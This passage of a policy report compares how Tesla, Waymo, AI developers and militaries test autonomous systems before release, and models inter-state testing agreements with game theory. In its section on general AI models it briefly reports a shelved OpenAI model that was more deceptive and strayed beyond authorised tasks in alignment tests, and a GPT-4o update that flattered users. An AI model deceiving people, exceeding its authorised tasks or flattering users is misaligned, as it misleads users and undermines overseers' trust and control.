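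Tesla started work on an improved detector seven months after the fatal crash and a day after reporting the crash to the regulator. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA escalated its investigation in March 2026, it still didn't know which cars had the update. The agency also suspects it hasn't heard of every crash, because limits in Tesla's internal data kept the company from consistently identifying them. That is partly a problem of capacity, but a company that puts software into millions of cars can choose to build better records first.

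Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with employees in the cars to supervise. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. That is about four times the rate for human drivers by Tesla's own figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and more than eight times the rate by an estimate based on federal data of one crash per 500,000 miles.

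Those ratios probably make the software look worse than it was. Robotaxi companies have had to report scrapes that most motorists would ignore. Tesla had also been the only operator to redact all of its crash narratives, and when it released the 17 narratives in May 2026, Electrek concluded that the system was not at fault in most of the crashes.

Tesla's later claims are also hard to assess. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reports that the company's AI chief told investors in July that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". Even if "notable" meant any injury, human drivers would have about a 29 percent chance of covering that distance in Austin without an injury crash, based on Waymo's published benchmark. In September Tesla launched the Cybercab, a car without a steering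 wheel or pedals. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in its first two months, but the crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven.

### Waymo

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

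An outside study came close to the figure from Waymo's own analysis, which deserves suspicion because the company was assessing its own product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The institute depended on Waymo for the mileage data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure even if the software drives no better.

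Both comparisons also leave out freeways, to which Waymo extended its passenger service in 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

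Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too, although California's order did not require this. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that it had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. The wider suspension is evidence of caution, but similar incidents had occurred on May 18, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second freeway halt of the year. Any changes Waymo made after the first halt had evidently not solved the problem. The motoring site Carscoops reported that by November 30 the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

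Waymo's city driving is therefore among the best verified uses of an autonomous system, but its freeway driving went into service with much less public evidence. A single safety score for the company would hide that difference.

### Matching miles, roads and crash definitions

Crash totals alone would rank the companies in the wrong order. IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was engaged on a public road. They judged that people would normally have reported only 22 percent to the police: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox (an Amazon company) and 10 involving others. Cruise may have had fewer of these crashes than Waymo simply because it drove less. NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it for driverless cars.

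Companies' crash rates are also comparable only if they drive on similar roads. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Suppose one company drives only in San Francisco and has 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, while another drives only in Phoenix and has 1.9. The Phoenix company has the lower rate, but it is only 3 percent below the rate for local human drivers, while the San Francisco company's is 63 percent below.

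The next table shows how Waymo's own results change with the definition of a crash. The figures for injury crashes are Waymo's and run to June 2026. The last column comes from the IIHS study, which ended in 2024.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Difference, injury crashes | Difference, police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% | −76% |
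| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% | +4% |

San Francisco is Waymo's best city by one measure and among its worst by the other. The two measures cover different periods, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of a city where its cars drive most, but minor collisions also affect the figures in the last column more. The Austin figure in that column is based on few crashes.

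Tesla's advertised statistics for FSD contain several mismatches of this kind. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators object that Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with national figures for crashes that required a tow truck, a broader category. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, much of which lacks modern safety equipment. Tesla counted a crash as involving FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Tesla's FSD count would therefore omit a crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel ten seconds before impact to correct the software.

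Outsiders often can't correct these comparisons because Tesla still withholds details of crashes involving its driver-assistance software. Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026) found three more fatal crashes in federal records but could learn little about them because the entries were redacted.

The companies are easier to rank on openness than on safety. Waymo publishes its mileage, Tesla has redacted its crash reports, and Cruise gave a regulator a false crash report. The openness ranking also needs caution, because a company with a good record has more reason to publish it. The differences may also reflect each company's market position more than its culture. Uber, Cruise and Tesla were trying to catch up with Waymo, and in the race models a competitor slightly behind has the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

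### Approval in the United States, Europe and China

No US federal official approves a new car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Those standards mainly concern equipment and crash protection, not how well software drives. Tesla certified the Cybercab in this way and put the first cars into service on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, partly to find out how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to a car without conventional controls (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

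States can add their own conditions, which vary widely. California requires permits for testing and for commercial service, and it restricted Waymo less than a week after the November incidents. Federal investigators listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors behind Herzberg's death in 2018.

The European Union uses type approval, which means a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The approval is then valid in other member states. EU rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles require the authority to examine the manufacturer's safety evidence and audit how it manages risk. The rules originally limited each approved type to 1,500 vehicles a year. Such a limit exposes fewer people to an undiscovered fault, but rare faults take longer to find because road evidence accumulates more slowly.

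China has relied heavily on city pilot programmes. Authorities in cities such as Beijing, Shenzhen and Wuhan let companies move from tests with a safety driver to tests without one, and then to paid rides, usually within set districts. National rules for driver assistance in private cars were looser, and carmakers advertised these features as "smart driving".

In March 2025 three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier at expressway roadworks in Anhui province. Driver-assistance software had been in control until seconds before impact. The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as autonomous driving or test unfinished software on customers, and it tightened control of software updates. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two private car models that could drive themselves without constant supervision, but only on specified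 roads and at limited speeds.

China was not clearly the laxer regulator. Tesla had been giving American customers test versions of FSD since 2020, which the Chinese ministry prohibited after one widely publicised crash. Before 2025 the two countries look more alike, since both let carmakers sell driver assistance to millions of people and investigated problems later. China may not enforce its strict instructions, and it has no public crash register comparable to NHTSA's, so outsiders can compare the two countries' rules but not how well they work.

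### Developers of general AI models

Companies that build general AI models, such as chatbots and coding agents, make a similar decision each time they release one. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The reports do not suggest that a regulator forced the decision, so the decision is evidence against the claim that AI companies release whatever they build.

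The same company had acted differently in April 2025. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an update to its GPT-4o model behaved slightly oddly, but the company released it because automated tests and trials with users looked good. The update flattered users so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI may have become less tolerant of risk since then. Or its tolerance may not have changed, and it may have been stricter in 2026 because a more capable model can do more damage. The evidence was also different, since the 2025 warning was an impression and the 2026 model failed the company's own standards.

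Companies also differ in how promptly they publish safety reports. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish one when they release a major model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report the following month. Customers could therefore use the model before outsiders could read the test results, though the delay doesn't prove that xAI skipped the tests.

The best-known attempt to compare companies systematically is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a voluntary questionnaire to collect evidence on eight companies across 35 indicators. Independent experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other American companies, Meta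 and xAI, and the three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. Nationality is a poor guide to an individual company's grade, since American companies ranged from near the bottom of the list to the top.

These grades have serious weaknesses as a measure of testing before release. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly, and one that writes good policies may ignore them under pressure. The experts' views about extreme risks also affect the grades. As with safety-climate surveys, it is unclear whether companies with better grades later have fewer incidents. In the Paris Call of November 2026, ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate". A rating would be more useful if it recorded each release decision and the test results that managers had seen beforehand.

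### Lessons for weapons

The methods used for driverless cars would improve comparisons of weapons. An army could record flight hours, terrain and jamming alongside each drone failure, as researchers record miles and road types for cars. California in effect imposed limited fielding on Waymo when it banned the company's cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets, and an army could similarly restrict where it uses a drone.

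Driverless cars' accident rates would transfer much less well to military drones, because nobody on the road is trying to defeat the car. A fault that appears once in a million miles of driving will probably stay that rare until engineers correct it. An enemy who finds a comparable fault in a drone can recreate the conditions that trigger it in every attack.

Car companies also answer to independent regulators who can demand records and stop them from operating. Despite these powers, Cruise gave officials a false record and Tesla gave them incomplete data. In most armed forces, the buyer, user and investigator of a weapon belong to the same ministry, and outsiders may never learn that a record exists.

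## What the differences imply for agreement on verification standards

Two rival states could each prefer that both test their autonomous weapons, and still field them untested. Whether an agreement on testing can prevent this depends on why the states would otherwise skip the tests.

### A game of mutual testing

Suppose two states each have a new drone and must decide whether to test it before fielding it, without knowing what the other will do. Testing takes time, so a state that tests alone is weaker for a while. Untested drones cause accidents, and some of these hurt both states, for example by starting a border fight. The table shows how good each outcome is for a state, on an arbitrary scale.

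| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| State tests | 4 | 0 |
| State skips | 3 | 2 |

A state that is sure its rival will test should test too, since its payoff is 4 rather than 3. If it is sure its rival will skip testing, it should also skip, since its payoff is 2 rather than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

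Most states will not be sure. If a state thinks its rival will test with probability *q*, testing is worth 4*q* on average, and skipping is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Testing is at least as good when

4*q* ≥ *q* + 2, so *q* ≥ 2/3.

If each state thinks there is a one in two chance that the other will test, each expects 2 from testing and 2.5 from skipping. Both therefore skip and get 2, although both would have got 4 if both had tested. Each will then see the other field an untested drone and conclude that its suspicion was right, even though neither state's leaders are reckless.

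Horowitz and Scharre warn of such a self-fulfilling prophecy in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security. They expect the pressure to skip tests to be strongest just before and during wars. They also qualify Horowitz's view that militaries are unusually careful, saying that armed forces arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind.

If skipping alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the only state with the drone could win a war with it, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Skipping is then worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 2, which is more than 4*q* for every possible *q*. Better information cannot solve this, because a state would skip even if it were certain its rival would test.

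Nobody knows the real payoffs, but official statements suggest that Washington, at least, is pessimistic about its rivals. The White House asserted in June 2026, without giving evidence, that America's competitors show little regard for human oversight of military AI. Chinese officials can read a published American strategy that lists testing among the "blockers" to remove, which gives them good reason to lower their estimate of *q*.

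### Remedies for different causes

A state will test only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to test too. The required probability depends on what the state loses by testing when its rival skips (2 − 0 = 2) and what it gains by testing when its rival tests (4 − 3 = 1). It equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/3. The next table shows how other reasons for skipping tests would change this result.

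| Reason for skipping | Change to the example | Belief needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief about the rival | None | 67% | Information about each other's testing |
| Poor test methods | Mutual testing is worth 3.2 instead of 4 | 91% | Shared methods and ranges |
| War | Testing alone is worth −4 instead of 0 | 86% | Faster tests, limited fielding, temporary exemptions |
| High risk tolerance | Skipping alone is worth 5 instead of 3 | None is enough | Inspection with penalties, or limits on the weapons |

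Information corrects mistaken beliefs only if the rival has a reason to trust it. A state that plans to skip testing gets 3 if its rival tests and 2 if its rival skips, so it would promise to test even though it didn't intend to. A signal is more convincing if sending it would hurt a state that planned to skip, such as paying for an independent test office and publishing its reports. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends public commitments to testing as a signal of this kind. It also advises governments not to boast of a decisive advantage or speak of an "AI arms race", since such language encourages rivals to hurry.

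Shared methods would help states that want to test but can't do it well, which is the situation many Chinese experts describe. For example, two militaries could compare ways of checking whether a simulation matches reality without showing each other the software they simulate. But better tests would also help a rival build better weapons. The article on just preparation accepts this drawback and argues that a state must weigh it against the danger of facing unreliable weapons.

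A standard with no provision for war would probably fail, because states at war would break it and others would stop taking it seriously. A workable exemption could cover one weapon in one set of conditions and lapse after six months unless the state had completed its tests. Letting an army use some of a drone's functions while it tests the rest would also help. In the peacetime example, this might raise the value of testing alone from 0 to 1, which would lower the belief needed from 67 to 50 percent.

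A real difference in risk tolerance requires stronger measures. Suppose that being the only state to skip testing is worth 5, that inspectors catch half the states that skip, and that those caught lose 4, perhaps because their suppliers stop selling them parts. The average penalty for skipping is then 2, which lowers its value to 3 if the rival tests and 0 if the rival skips. Testing becomes the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will test. Inspection without a penalty could make matters worse, because it might only confirm that the rival was not testing.

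### The 22 model practices

The most direct evidence that experts from rival states can agree on testing is a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed in December 2024. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), they discussed and revised it for nearly two years in a track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between academics and former officials). Earlier meetings included people with military, intelligence, diplomatic, legal, business and computing backgrounds, some of them from Russia, but CNAS does not list Russians among the experts who completed the paper.

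The 22 practices cover weapons and related military systems in which AI plays a significant part. A fuller, unsigned version, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, explains many of them (the initials stand for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Among other things, it calls on militaries to:

- test in conditions as close as possible to those of real use, with synthetic data to fill the gaps where real data are scarce;
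- test the whole system as well as its parts;
- test again before moving a system to a different environment, and keep testing until they retire it;
- find out whether operators can really supervise the system under operational conditions;
- use "red teams", groups that attack the design in order to expose errors nobody expected;
- produce the evidence that lawyers need for a legal weapons review.

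Under these practices, an army that had tested its tank-hunting drone in winter would have to test it again before sending it to a desert. Test plans should also specify how far a military will rely on simulation and how it will check the simulations, especially if an enemy is likely to deceive the software.

The experts want states to share lessons from developing and using military AI and to publish parts of their test procedures. The fuller version suggests releasing the criteria for setting test rigour and rating the severity of accidents. If China and Russia did this, outsiders could fill many of the gaps in a comparison of written rules. The experts also want governments to consider standards for investigating serious incidents, including whether an investigation should ever extend beyond the country concerned.

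The practices contain no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. They come closest for generative AI, where errors in critical systems must stay within "negligible limits" that testers specify, but each military would choose its own limits. The summary mentions independent red teams, yet neither version requires people outside the programme to run the main tests. The practices also contain no exemption for war. Until states have more experience, the experts recommend "caution, pause, and review", which an army losing a war is unlikely to accept. The experts leave governments to consider whether any practices should become binding and how to enforce them.

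Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that most existing frameworks for military AI state broad principles but lack concrete measures of how a system performs. Without common measures, two states could follow all 22 practices and still field the same drone on very different evidence.

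No government is known to have adopted the practices. Several of the practices, such as realistic testing and retesting after changes, were already American policy, so American compliance with those would not show that the white paper had any influence. The agreement shows that specialists from rival countries can describe good testing in similar terms, but it is much weaker evidence that their governments would pay for such testing or let others check it.

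Other unofficial talks have lasted. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and Brookings (2025) counted 11 rounds by January 2025, under two American presidents. Members of both delegations contributed to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. American and Chinese experts also met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time their governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva (DefenseScoop, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). Chinese and European experts met four times in 2024 and 2025, according to *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that co-hosted the meetings.

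### Declarations, summits and alliance standards

Governments' promises are less detailed than the model practices. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The declaration calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes another provision, that "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit a system's methods, data and documentation. Those personnel belong to the state that owns the system, so the provision gives rivals no access. More than 50 states have endorsed the non-binding declaration, but China and Russia have not.

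A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support since it began:

| Summit | Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

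Refusing to sign is a poor measure of a state's lasting attitude to testing. The American position changed with the president, while China endorsed one document and declined the next two under the same leader. A state that tests carefully could also object to something else in the text. Grantland and colleagues note that the Trump administration complains in its AI plan that too many international efforts promote "burdensome" regulations, an objection to the forum as much as to testing.

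The summits have at least given specialists somewhere to discuss methods. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, 2024) describes a panel in Seoul where participants stressed the need to communicate test results to the people who use AI systems and decide where to use them. This matters in practice for any agreement, because commanders can't take a test's limits into account if they don't know about the test.

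NATO can agree on more technical detail because its members already share many standards. One of them, STANAG 4671, sets airworthiness requirements for larger fixed-wing military drones, though it does not cover whether they attack the right target. In 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, but members still approve their own weapons. Common standards would help allies trust one another's tests but would do little to reassure Russia or China.

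The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026 covers advanced AI in general. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, because a company that learns of a rival's accident can test for the same fault.

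### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The United States, Russia and China all take part in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) advised states to conduct legal reviews and to repeat them after any change that significantly affected how a weapon chose its targets. It also advised them to learn a weapon's capabilities and limitations through testing, "including realistic simulations". It did not mention field trials or independent testers, so a state could have complied with much less evidence than the American directive requires. The draft said states "should" take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations",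 which implied that the measures were voluntary. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked delegates to delete the second phrase and turn the text into a binding treaty.

Delegates adopted a final text by consensus in early September, after late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final text no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, or to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The removal of the reference to reliability matters most for a testing standard, because much of testing measures reliability.

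The group's result still supports testing to some extent, though indirectly. When Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented it at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, he described a requirement that the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances can be understood. An army could hardly meet that requirement without testing, but it would decide for itself how much testing was enough.

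The talks also made progress on definitions, giving rival states a common starting point for deciding which weapons a testing standard would cover. According to a United Nations transcript, before the group adopted its report, the chair put on record how delegates should read the description of an autonomous weapon. A weapon that attacks a particular formation chosen by its users can fall outside the description, but one that picks its own targets from a general class cannot. The American directive draws almost the same line between a chosen group of tanks and any tank of a certain model. Unlike American policy, the UN description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended, so a munition with an autonomous mode that no army has switched on would seem to qualify.

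States disagree much more about what the rules should require. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law was sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Austria objected that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and warned that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

The review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were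 open to negotiating binding rules, but under the consensus rule even a large majority can't start negotiations.

The opponents included a democracy and an autocracy, so form of government does not explain this division either. Both states have large arms industries and make many autonomous weapons, so they have more to lose from binding rules than most supporters do.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other groups of states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new UN forum on military uses of AI whose scope extends beyond weapons. Data on how each state tests its systems could be easier to discuss there than in negotiations over a ban.

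### Precedents from aviation and the Cold War

States already let outsiders inspect how they oversee safety in civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has run mandatory audits of its members since 1999. Auditors use a standard list of questions on matters such as aviation law, licensing and inspector training. A state's score is the percentage of questions with a satisfactory answer. Scores have ranged from below 20 percent to above 95 percent, with a world average of about 70 percent. Many of the lowest-scoring states are poor or war-torn, which suggests that low scores reflect a lack of capacity more than indifference to crashes.

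ICAO cannot close an airline, but its audits can lead other countries to restrict flights. After the audits revealed serious problems in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand reorganised its regulator, and ICAO withdrew its public warning in 2017. A similar audit of military testing could check whether a state has independent testers, suitable ranges and a procedure for retesting new software, without examining any particular weapon. It would measure capacity and organisation, not how often the weapons fail. Governments would also have less reason to agree to it, because they do not need other countries' permission to field weapons, as their airlines do to land abroad.

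Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's safety certificates instead of repeating all the work. Civil regulators do this through bilateral agreements. European military aviation authorities answer a common set of questions about their staff and procedures, and each uses the others' answers to decide how far to trust their certificates. Armies that buy the same drone could recognise one another's trials in this way and repeat only the tests that depend on their own climate or enemy.

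A regulator that accepts another country's certification can also adopt its mistakes. Many regulators relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after their software repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 346 people. China grounded the model two days before the United States did, and European regulators conducted their own review before letting it fly again. A state that accepts foreign tests therefore still needs enough experts to question them.

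The closest precedent between military rivals is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and near misses. Their navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to give warning of dangerous exercises. Officers met regularly to discuss violations. Dangerous encounters became less common, although the agreement did not limit the number of ships or require inspections.

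The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union worked partly because the victim of a violation saw it happen. Both states also signed the Biological Weapons Convention that year, but the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret weapons programme in laboratories that no foreigner could inspect. A skipped software test is similarly hard for outsiders to see, so rivals may find it easier to begin with rules about visible behaviour. For example, they could agree that uncrewed boats will keep a minimum distance from foreign warships. If an untested boat broke the rule, the warship's crew would see it, and the boat's owner would have a reason to test the next one.

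### Objections to a common standard

One objection is that nobody can verify compliance with a software standard. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* adds that AI changes so quickly that even an accurate assessment of a rival's systems may soon be out of date. A drone could pass a trial in front of foreign observers and receive different software the next day.

Supporters of a standard can reply that inspectors could examine the organisation that tests the code, as ICAO's auditors do, or watch some of the trials, instead of judging the code itself. Sixty flights without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only in the conditions of those flights, so observers would need to choose some of the conditions. A state could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each version it tests, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters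 the software but does not reveal how the software works. After an accident, investigators who recovered the drone's memory could check whether it was running a tested version. These methods offer partial assurance at best, because none of them shows in advance that a state will field only the software it has tested.

Governments also fear that test results would expose their weaknesses. In the final hours of the September talks, Turkey put on record that the text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. The Pentagon gave a related reason for withdrawing its old test reports. The concern is justified for some details. If a report revealed that a drone could not recognise tanks under a certain kind of netting, an enemy would use that netting to hide its tanks.

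A state can describe how it tested a weapon without publishing sensitive details. It could disclose that independent testers flew a drone 200 times, including in winter and under jamming, and that the drone met its reliability requirement, while keeping the jamming frequencies and the types of failure secret. The United States already discloses its procedure for legal weapons reviews but not its findings on particular weapons. Rivals would learn less from such a summary than from full results, and they might doubt it. But a state that issued a false summary would take some risk, since evidence from wreckage or a defector could later disprove it.

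The remaining objection is that rivals will cheat. In the original game they have no reason to, because a state that expects its rival to test gets 4 by testing and only 3 by cheating. The objection is much stronger if a state gets 5 by skipping tests while its rival tests. Even then, states that field new weapons every year may keep testing, because cheating could end the agreement. Suppose a state values each round at 90 percent of the one before, and its rival would stop testing permanently if it detected cheating. Cheating once gains the state 1 immediately, but if the rival detects it, the state gets 2 instead of 4 in every later round, a loss worth 18 today. A chance of detection above 1 in 18, or about 6 percent, is then enough to deter cheating.

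This calculation assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state. If they made a false accusation in 5 percent of rounds, the agreement would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten rounds, even if nobody cheated. States would therefore need a way to investigate an accusation before responding to it, much as American and Soviet naval officers met to review each other's complaints.
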